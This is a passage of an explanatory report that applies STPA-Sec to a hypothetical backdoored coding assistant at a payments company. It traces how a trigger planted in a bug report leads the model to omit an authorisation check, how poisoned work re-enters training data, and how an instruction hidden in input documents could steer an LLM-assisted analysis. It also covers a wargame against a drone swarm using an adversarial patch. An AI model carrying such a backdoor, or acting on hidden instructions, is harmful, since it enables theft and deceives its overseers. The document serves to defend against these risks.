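
In the example, the flaw leads to the loss only under certain conditions:

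> L1 = F1 and trigger and permission and absent check and theft

The attacker can supply the trigger and carry out the theft. However the flaw got into the weights, the company can prevent this loss by withholding the permission or enforcing the check.

The trigger is a condition in the assistant's environment, and it can arise without anything failing. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* likewise attributes some unsafe control actions to the environment and the state of the system. An analyst who examines only the assistant will miss the public bug-report form, which lets strangers choose part of the assistant's input.

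### The exposure window

The exposure window runs from the release of a flawed version until no copy of it is running or able to start. In the example it lasts 221 days.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Release, 2 March | Trigger, 8 September | 190 |
| Trigger, 8 September | First theft, 21 September | 13 |
| First theft, 21 September | Suspension, 24 September | 3 |
| Suspension, 24 September | Withdrawal of the last copy, 9 October | 15 |
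| **Total** | | **221** |

Detecting the theft faster would have saved money but shortened the window by at most three days. Withdrawing every copy within two days of the hub's notice would have shortened it much more, to 136 days, and closed it before the attacker filed the bug report. A shorter window doesn't guarantee that the loss is prevented, because the attacker decides when to use the trigger and could have used it in April.

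Ordinary use would probably not have exposed the backdoor earlier. If the assistant reads 200 bug reports a day and one report in a million contains the trigger by chance, it has about a 3.7% chance of encountering the trigger within 190 days.

The code that an assistant writes has its own exposure window. The faulty refund routine was in service for 15 days, and suspending the assistant would not have removed it. If the assistant submitted 100 changes a day, the company would have 20,600 changes to review after the suspension. Engineers can start with the changes that followed bug reports containing the trigger, if they know the trigger and the company has kept the reports.

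### Delays and checks that go out of date

Time lags weaken any control loop, and Leveson describes two ways to deal with them. An organisation can give authority to people who get information sooner, for example by letting the monitoring team suspend the assistant without waiting for a manager. It can also set limits in advance, so that safety doesn't depend on late feedback. The payments company cannot count on learning about a backdoor before the trigger appears, so a standing ban on changes to authorisation code is more useful than a plan to impose one after an incident.

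Parts of a control structure can also change at different speeds, which Leveson calls *asynchronous evolution*. In 1994, two US F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighters had new jam-resistant radios that could not communicate with the helicopters' older ones. The fighters also carried older radios, and their commanders could have told the pilots to use those radios, as they did for other friendly aircraft.

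In June, the payments company gives the assistant permission to edit refund code but does not change its evaluation. The February approval covered an assistant without that permission, and may have been reasonable for that job. Nobody has altered the record or the weights since, so every hash still matches, but an undetected flaw could now do more harm.

Carlucci and colleagues have published a constraint that covers this case. It requires safeguards to match the deployed model's capabilities and autonomy at all times. If the model exceeds what the safeguards were set up for, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. At the payments company, a program could compare the assistant's current permissions with those in the approval record and block any that the evaluators had not considered.

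That comparison works only if the approval record lists the assumptions behind the decision. Leveson gives the example of TCAS, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. Its designers required it to work for aircraft closing at up to 1,200 knots horizontally and 10,000 feet per minute vertically. They based these limits on the performance of aircraft at the time and recorded that reasoning. If aircraft become faster or controllers allow them to fly closer together, engineers can use the record to find which parts of the safety analysis need repeating.

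Organisations often do less of this work once a product is in use. Leveson quotes the inquiry into the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which found that several safety organisations had lost capacity after NASA declared the Shuttle operational. The payments company would make a similar mistake if it moved all its evaluators to version 13 on the day it released version 12.

### Logs that return as training data

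The chain can also lead from operation back to development. Qi and colleagues describe machine-learning development as a spiral, in which developers use data from a model in service to train the next one. At the payments company, the monitoring team selects changes that passed the tests and that nobody reversed, assuming these are examples of good work.

Suppose the team collects its examples on 15 September. The faulty refund routine has been in service for six days, and the thefts will not start for another six. The training set for version 13 therefore includes the routine as a success. If the company later withdraws version 12 and retrains from clean weights, these examples could reintroduce the fault.

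A simple model shows when such a loop fades and when it grows. Let *G* be the number of bad examples in the next training set for each bad example in the current one:

> G = w × p × s

Here *w* is the number of bad changes the new version writes for each bad example in its training set, *p* is the share of those changes that reach service, and *s* is the share the team selects for training. With w = 3, p = 0.8 and s = 0.5, *G* is 1.2. If each training set replaces the previous one, 100 bad examples become about 249 after five rounds. If the team selects half as many changes, *G* falls to 0.6 and about 8 bad examples remain after five rounds.

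These numbers are invented, and a real *G* would vary from one version to the next. An attacker could raise *G* by filing more bug reports that contain the trigger. Still, the formula shows three places to intervene. Better tests reduce *p*, and stricter selection reduces *s*. Training against the fault reduces *w*, but only after somebody has found the fault.

The following unsafe control actions are also new.

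| The monitoring team... | Hazard | Security constraint | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| selects a change for retraining before its fault has come to light | H4 | Changes must wait for a fixed period after entering service | Faults that take longer to appear |
| keeps a withdrawn version's changes in the training data | H4 | The logs must record which version wrote each change, so that the team can remove them all | Code that people copied from those changes |
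| selects mostly the assistant's own work | H4 | A set share of the examples must come from people working without the assistant | Mistakes that people and the assistant have in common |

A 30-day wait would have kept the refund routine out of the September training set, because the theft exposed the routine's fault 15 days after it entered service. The wait would not keep out code with a fault that nobody exploits for a year.

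### Records for tracing and recall

When the hub removes the stranger's model, the company still has its copy, and other companies still have theirs, along with any models they have built from them. Recalling the model means finding all of these, which requires records made before anything went wrong.

A *software bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. An *AI bill of materials* also lists the models and datasets, with information about their origin. A provenance record gives the history of each item. Investigators use both kinds of record to trace a faulty routine back to the model's source, and engineers handling a recall use them to find every version that came from a bad file.

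The engineer can't do this search with hashes alone, because fine-tuning changes the weights and so gives version 12 a different hash from the stranger's copy. The engineer can connect the two only if the record for version 12 includes the hash of the model it started from. The mobile-app team's compressed copy has another hash, so it needs its own record pointing to version 12.

Official guidance on these records is recent. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies described the idea in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed in May with a list of about 50 elements, several of which would help in a recall.

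| Question in a recall | Element in the G7 list |
|---|---|
| Which file is affected? | Model hash value |
| Which models did it come from, and which came from it? | Model description |
| What data went into it? | Dataset provenance and dataset hash |
| Does data from the service go into later training? | System data usage |
| Whom can the company contact? | Model producer |

The description element may contain a model's ancestry, capabilities and known limitations, but it is free text, which is hard for a program to search. The list also has an element for relationships between software components, which could record that one model derives from another. The working group considered adding a system's level of autonomy, which would help people judge how much damage a compromise could do, but left it out.

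The elements are voluntary, and the working group warns that a bill of materials cannot secure a supply chain by itself. Organisations also have to connect it to tools that track vulnerabilities and security notices. At the payments company, a complete list that nobody used would not have changed what happened on 14 July. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a page from the French cybersecurity agency, presents shorter response times as a benefit of such records but gives no measurements.

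Friedman and Leiserson are more critical of the G7 list. In *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, they argue that a list of optional elements cannot serve as a minimum. They also consider some elements, such as "security controls", too open-ended for organisations to fill in consistently. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can already store much of this information, so the main obstacle is the lack of agreement on what everyone must include. The memo proposes starting with a smaller set that suppliers could provide now.

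An AI system also contains ordinary software, which needs its own list of components. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published on 29 July 2026 with agencies from several other countries, updates the guidance for these lists. It replaces a US document from 2021, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*. The payments company would use the software list in the record to find assistants trained with a compromised library.

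Some suppliers will not publish their training data, for reasons such as privacy. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends including a cryptographic reference to the dataset instead of the data. The supplier could later prove which dataset it used. But a customer who has only this reference cannot search the dataset for a poisoned file and has to ask the supplier to do it.

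### How complete the records are

Most public records would not support a full recall. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average bill scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 69.

| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
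| Name, version and identifier | 100% |
| Any description | 99.99% |
| A meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Known technical limitations | 16.74% |

An engineer could therefore identify nearly any of these models but could find the datasets behind only two in five. The two figures for descriptions differ because almost all the descriptions were placeholders, so counting filled fields can mislead. Some of the missing information may exist on the models' pages. Several fields, including intended use, were empty in every bill, so the program that generated the bills may have been unable to extract them.

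Records of how one model became another are also incomplete. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) studied 317,133 language models on Hugging Face and found that more than half of the entries for licence and reuse method were empty. The reuse method matters in a recall because it affects what a copy may have inherited. Compression stores the same weights less precisely, fine-tuning trains them further, and merging combines the weights of several models.

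Ajibode and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the missing labels from each model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. This increased the number of traceable reuse chains from 31,795 to 131,788. The new labels are only predictions, and a dishonest publisher could edit the files they depend on. A hub could use the labels to decide whom to warn first, but not to clear a model of suspicion.

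Information about pretraining is scarcer still for models released only as weights. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 models or groups of models against 24 requirements. The 27 released only as weights met 5.2 requirements on average, compared with 16.1 for those released with substantial training code and data as well. Only 5 of the 27 had documentation that adequately explained how the developers had acquired their data. If a website was found to have served poisoned pages, the payments company probably could not find out whether its base model had been trained on them.

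Newer models do not reliably come with better records. Across Islam and Zaman's 24 comparisons of successive releases in the same family, the score fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. The first Llama report, for example, named its data sources and the proportion taken from each, but later Llama reports gave only broader categories. An engineer cannot fill such a gap from an older report unless the developer confirms that the information still applies.

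The company has more control over its own records. It can log the hash of every model it downloads, every version it trains and every copy that a team makes, regardless of what the publisher discloses. In the worked example, those records would have been enough for the company to act on the hub's notice.

### Incidents that run the whole chain

As of December 2026, there appears to be no well-documented case in which an attacker planted a backdoor in a model and the model later caused a loss while in operation. Known incidents cover only parts of this sequence.

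| Case | How far it went | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Milstar | From an error in development to the loss of a satellite | An attacker and a trained model |
| XZ Utils | From a planted backdoor to test versions of Linux | A trained model, and any known use of the backdoor |
| Ray and LiteLLM | From compromised development software to stolen keys or computing power | A trained model that caused the loss |
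| Backdoor experiments | From poisoned training to harmful output | A real victim |

The XZ Utils backdoor came closest to a deliberate attack with this many steps. The thefts through Ray and LiteLLM took fewer because they did not require a model to be deployed and then encounter a trigger.

Some cases could also have gone unrecognised. After the refund theft, an investigator would find a missing authorisation check, which looks like an ordinary programming mistake. The company might correct the routine, add a test and close the case without suspecting a problem in the model's weights.

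To tell the difference, the investigator could give version 12 the September bug report again, 20 times as written and 20 times with the suspicious phrase removed. If the check is missing from 17 of the first 20 routines and none of the others, a simple mistake is no longer plausible. This test requires the original report, the same settings and the same weights, so the company should keep a copy of any version it withdraws, isolated from the payment software.

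## How much the analysis finds and what it costs

Once the payments company knows how the refund theft happened, it can easily list the constraints that would have stopped it. Before the theft, an analyst has to find that path among hundreds of others, and the company has to decide whether the search is worth the analyst's time. There is little published evidence on whether analysts find such paths or whether the search is worth the time, and most of it comes from safety analysis, where nobody is attacking the system.

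### A wargame with a drone swarm

Walsh and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, presented a direct test of STPA-Sec in March 2026. In their wargame, a swarm of drones watches the perimeter of a military base. One operator tells an AI agent what the swarm should do. The agent sends missions to the drones, a computer-vision model reports what the sensors pick up, and the operator receives alerts about intruders.

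The defenders followed the usual steps of STPA-Sec and prioritized countermeasures that would work in several scenarios. The attackers used a modified form in which they first chose the losses they wanted to cause. With little knowledge of the defenders' design, they worked out what any such swarm would have to do, such as avoid obstacles and remember what to report, and then looked for unsafe control actions in those tasks.

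Both teams listed the same four losses, although the defenders put loss of life first and the attackers put loss of sensitive information first. The hazards they listed also largely matched, but the defenders missed the hazard of a drone becoming uncontrollable. The attackers proposed 21 attacks.

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the attack relevant to the defenders' system? | 20 | | 1 |
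| Had the defenders anticipated it? | 10 | | 11 |
| Did it succeed? | 3 | 7 | 11 |

Three of the attacks tried to cause the same unsafe control action, in which a drone raises no alert although an unidentified person is present. Disguising intruders as friendly troops failed because the defenders had planned to identify their own side by machine-readable tags. Luring a drone away with ambiguous signals succeeded. The third attack used an *adversarial patch*, a pattern designed to make a vision model overlook whoever wears it. The defenders had considered two countermeasures, but a practical test would have been needed to judge them.

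So the defenders failed to anticipate about half of the attacks. That figure is weak evidence about other systems. Even if the 21 attacks were a random sample of all possible ones, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to 70%. No other team defended the same swarm with a different method, so we can't tell from the exercise whether STPA-Sec helped. The exercise does show that attackers can use the method too, and that a wargame can identify countermeasures that need testing.

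Both teams used versions of one method, so they may also have missed the same things, and model development seems to be one of them. The control diagram included the operator, the agent, the vision model and the flight controls, but not the people who trained the vision model. Walsh and colleagues name poisoned training data as a threat in their introduction, but none of the attacks listed on their slides targets training data. The closest one uses false alarms to corrupt the agent's memory while the swarm is in service.

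A backdoor in the vision model could have had the same effect as the patch, but the diagram has no controller responsible for preventing backdoors. A wargame about the payments company would have to let the attackers play a rating contractor or the publisher of a downloaded model.

### Hours, training and paperwork

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani and colleagues report that their lead author spent 10 to 12 hours applying STPA to one scope, such as the preparation of training data. This excludes time spent on the workshops with 15 artists and the eight one-hour interviews that supplied the information. The researchers call the result a proof of concept, and they examined four of the six control actions in the data-preparation scope. If each of the payments company's six loops took as long as one scope, the analysis would take 60 to 72 hours, plus more time to look for deliberate causes.

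Mylius estimates that a person who already works in system safety needs a few weeks to learn the method, and suggests that AI companies start by having one or two people analyse a single threat. Later analyses can reuse parts of the first.

Adding development to the diagram makes the analysis slower and harder. Qi and colleagues rate the time and difficulty of DeepSTPA, their extended version of STPA, as "high" and those of ordinary STPA as "low". They based these ratings on their own judgement and did not measure hours.

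The number of entries also grows quickly, because each control action can be unsafe in four ways and each of those can have four kinds of loss scenario. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a small system with 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. The payments company's control table has about 20 control actions. An engineer who spent ten minutes reading each of the 320 scenarios would need 53 hours.

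*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) summarises earlier research in which developers complained that STPA looked useful but was too slow for rapid development. They often lacked the expertise and wanted more support and better incentives from their managers before taking it on. Two weeks is not long to spend analysing software that moves customers' money, but a team that releases a new version every week can't repeat the whole analysis each time.

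### Language models as assistants

Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model, to help analyse a simple application that recommends hiking trails, and identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. Merging similar entries left 50 hazards, still far more than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas advise. Some were not hazards as the handbook defines them; the lack of a central dashboard, for instance, is a missing control. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis quickly became unmanageable.

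Early results on quality were poor. Thomas (2024), in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, gave ChatGPT the STPA handbook and asked for a satellite's losses and hazards. It listed component malfunctions, which the handbook rules out, yet its output stated that it had followed the guidelines. After 22 rounds and about two hours, it had produced two hazards. Thomas estimates that a person would take 10 to 20 minutes. He used simple prompts and a model that is now more than two years old.

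Raeisdanaei and colleagues got better results by giving GPT-4o a control diagram and worked examples. Reviewers judged 39 of its 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of its 50 loss scenarios to be correct and useful. But the reviewers seem to have been lenient. They accepted all 22 loss scenarios about hazards of other systems mentioned in the prompt, such as a satellite that cannot collect data, even though the diagram showed an aircraft's brakes. The brake example also came from the public handbook, which may have been in GPT-4o's training data. The scores cover only what the model wrote, so they don't measure how much it missed.

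Omissions are harder to control than mistakes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action. The language model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. Even so, the average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 to 183 across five models. Repeated runs of the same model usually gave similar counts, so chance does not explain the range. A more likely reason is that the model also proposes the control structure, and any controller it leaves out gets no slots.

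Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to this class of tools and found, among other hazards, that an attacker could tamper with the system description to steer the analysis. If the payments company included documents from public repositories in that description, an attacker could hide an instruction in one of them for the model to skip the data team's loop. The tool built by Tetteh and colleagues treats the description as untrusted and records a hash of every prompt and response.

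The person using the tool is also a controller. Thomas draws the control loop with a human facilitator who instructs the chatbot, corrects it and accepts its work, and a chatbot that returns results with assurances about them. In this loop, accepting an incomplete analysis is an unsafe control action, and the assurances are misleading feedback.

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that an AI draft narrows what the reviewer thinks about. Reviewers check the hazards it lists and spend less time looking for missing ones. Siddique estimates that 60% to 70% of the effort goes to checking, but the argument as a whole is theoretical. The practical advice is still easy to follow. The analyst can list hazards first and then ask the model for gaps, or the two can work separately before somebody merges the results. The payments company should also use a different model from the one under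 analysis, since a backdoored assistant might leave out how its backdoor got in.

Current models would probably make fewer mistakes than the ones tested, but they would shorten the 53 hours of reading only if the company trusted them to decide which scenarios to drop.

### Different analysts, different results

*STPA Primer*, an introduction to the method, says that STPA finds all the causes that other techniques find, and more. That may be true when the method is applied ideally, but it has performed less well in tests with real analysts. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) compared STPA with two other systems-based methods. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity. Reliability here meant whether the same analyst reached the same results on different occasions.

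The closest evidence on agreement between analysts concerns CAST, the related method for investigating past losses. Hulme and Stanton, in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, compared the work of 30 expert analysts. Their agreement was again weak to moderate, though significantly higher with CAST than with the other two methods. Analysts have to imagine more about a future attack than about an accident that has already happened, so those using STPA-Sec might well agree less.

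In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues suggest using several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, and comparing their lists. If two analysts each find 60% of the scenarios and their omissions are unrelated, together they find 84%. But their omissions will often be related. Two safety engineers who have never heard of subliminal learning will both leave it out, so the payments company would do better to pair a safety engineer with someone who studies attacks on machine learning.

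### Choosing what to fix first

STPA gives the company its 320 scenarios but does not rank them by likelihood. Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), an older method, lists and ranks the ways each part or step can fail. The analyst scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to get the ranking.

For attacks, such a ranking can be more precise than the analyst's knowledge justifies. Suppose an analyst scores a backdoor 10 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 9 for difficulty of detection, for a product of 180. A routine coding mistake with scores of 5, 9 and 4 also gets 180. Raising the backdoor's likelihood from 2 to 4 would double its product, and the analyst could not determine from published data which likelihood is right. Attackers also respond to defences, so defending against the most likely attack may make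 another more likely.

Without such scores, the company could start, as the defenders in the wargame did, with constraints that cover many scenarios, such as the independent test for unauthorised refunds. It can also compare the access each attack needs. Anyone with an account can publish a poisoned file, but altering the compiler requires access to the build machines or to a supplier's software. The access needed is a rough guide to opportunity, but it doesn't account for how many people want to try.

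### Changing pipelines and closed suppliers

A control diagram goes out of date when the company adds a data source or gives the assistant a new permission. Rismani and colleagues' PHASE guideline treats this as a separate kind of loss scenario, in which retraining or wider use outpaces the safeguards. But somebody still has to notice the change and reopen the analysis.

Software can do part of this work. *STPA enabled safety assessment in the architecting of complex systems* describes how to generate control structures automatically from a model of a system's architecture, which saves time and keeps the two consistent. Raeisdanaei and colleagues write the analysis as Python code, so engineers can track changes to it with the tools they already use for software. The payments company could also block a release whenever the data sources or base model have changed since the last review of the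 affected loop. No such tool would catch a change that nobody records, such as two rating contractors starting to share an account.

Suppliers are a harder problem because the company cannot see who controls what inside the organisation that trained its base model. In the wargame, the attackers listed five responsibilities that any drone swarm of this kind must have, and all five existed in the defenders' system. Similar reasoning could partly solve the company's problem. Any developer of a language model must choose data, check it, limit who can alter the weights and approve the release, so the company could ask its supplier for evidence of each. An unknown supplier on a model hub may not reply, which is itself a reason to choose another model.

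### What a control diagram reveals

The control view is most useful for finding problems in how people work together. Rismani and colleagues' 2023 study applied both FMEA and STPA to the same data-preparation stage, and each method produced 22 entries. The FMEA entries concerned filter faults, such as removing too much or too little data. The STPA entries covered filter faults too, along with the possibility that the team setting the requirements would deliver them too late for the product team to use. The study did not include an attacker, but an attacker would benefit from the same delay.

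The table sorts some of the payments company's problems by how much of each problem an analyst could see without knowing the attack research. This sorting does not come from a published analysis.

| Problem | What the control structure reveals | What only attack research reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The hub removes a backdoored model, and the company keeps using it | Missing feedback: nobody follows the hub's notices | Little |
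| Somebody loosens the release rules | An unowned decision: nobody has to approve changes to the rules | Little |
| The administrator promotes a backdoored version that passed its tests | Misplaced trust: the administrator relies on evaluators who did not look for triggers | A backdoored model can score as well as a sound one |
| The data team approves poisoned public code | Weak feedback: the team reads only a few of the files | A small, nearly fixed number of files may be enough |
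| The data team approves examples written by another model | Misplaced trust in the other model | Harmless-looking text can pass on a trait |
| The service runs a compiled copy of the tested weights | The evaluators and the service use different files | A backdoor can appear only after compilation |

Unowned decisions are also what Carlucci and colleagues found in the public safety frameworks, without needing any knowledge of how backdoors work.

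For poisoned code, an analyst who has not read the research can still identify the right unsafe control action, which is the data team approving a dataset that contains enough poison to plant a backdoor. But the analyst could then choose the wrong constraint, such as the 0.001% limit on unverified sources, which would not have protected the largest model in the pretraining experiments. The entry would look complete, and a reviewer who knew only STPA would have no reason to question it.

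Qi and colleagues similarly concede that a fuller list of causes for their braking example would need experts in reinforcement learning. Analysts can get some of that knowledge from catalogues of known attacks, such as NIST's guide or MITRE ATLAS. They have to keep checking these catalogues, because new research can show that an ordinary control action is unsafe. Before researchers reported subliminal learning in 2025, an analyst would have had little reason to ask which model had written a list of random numbers.
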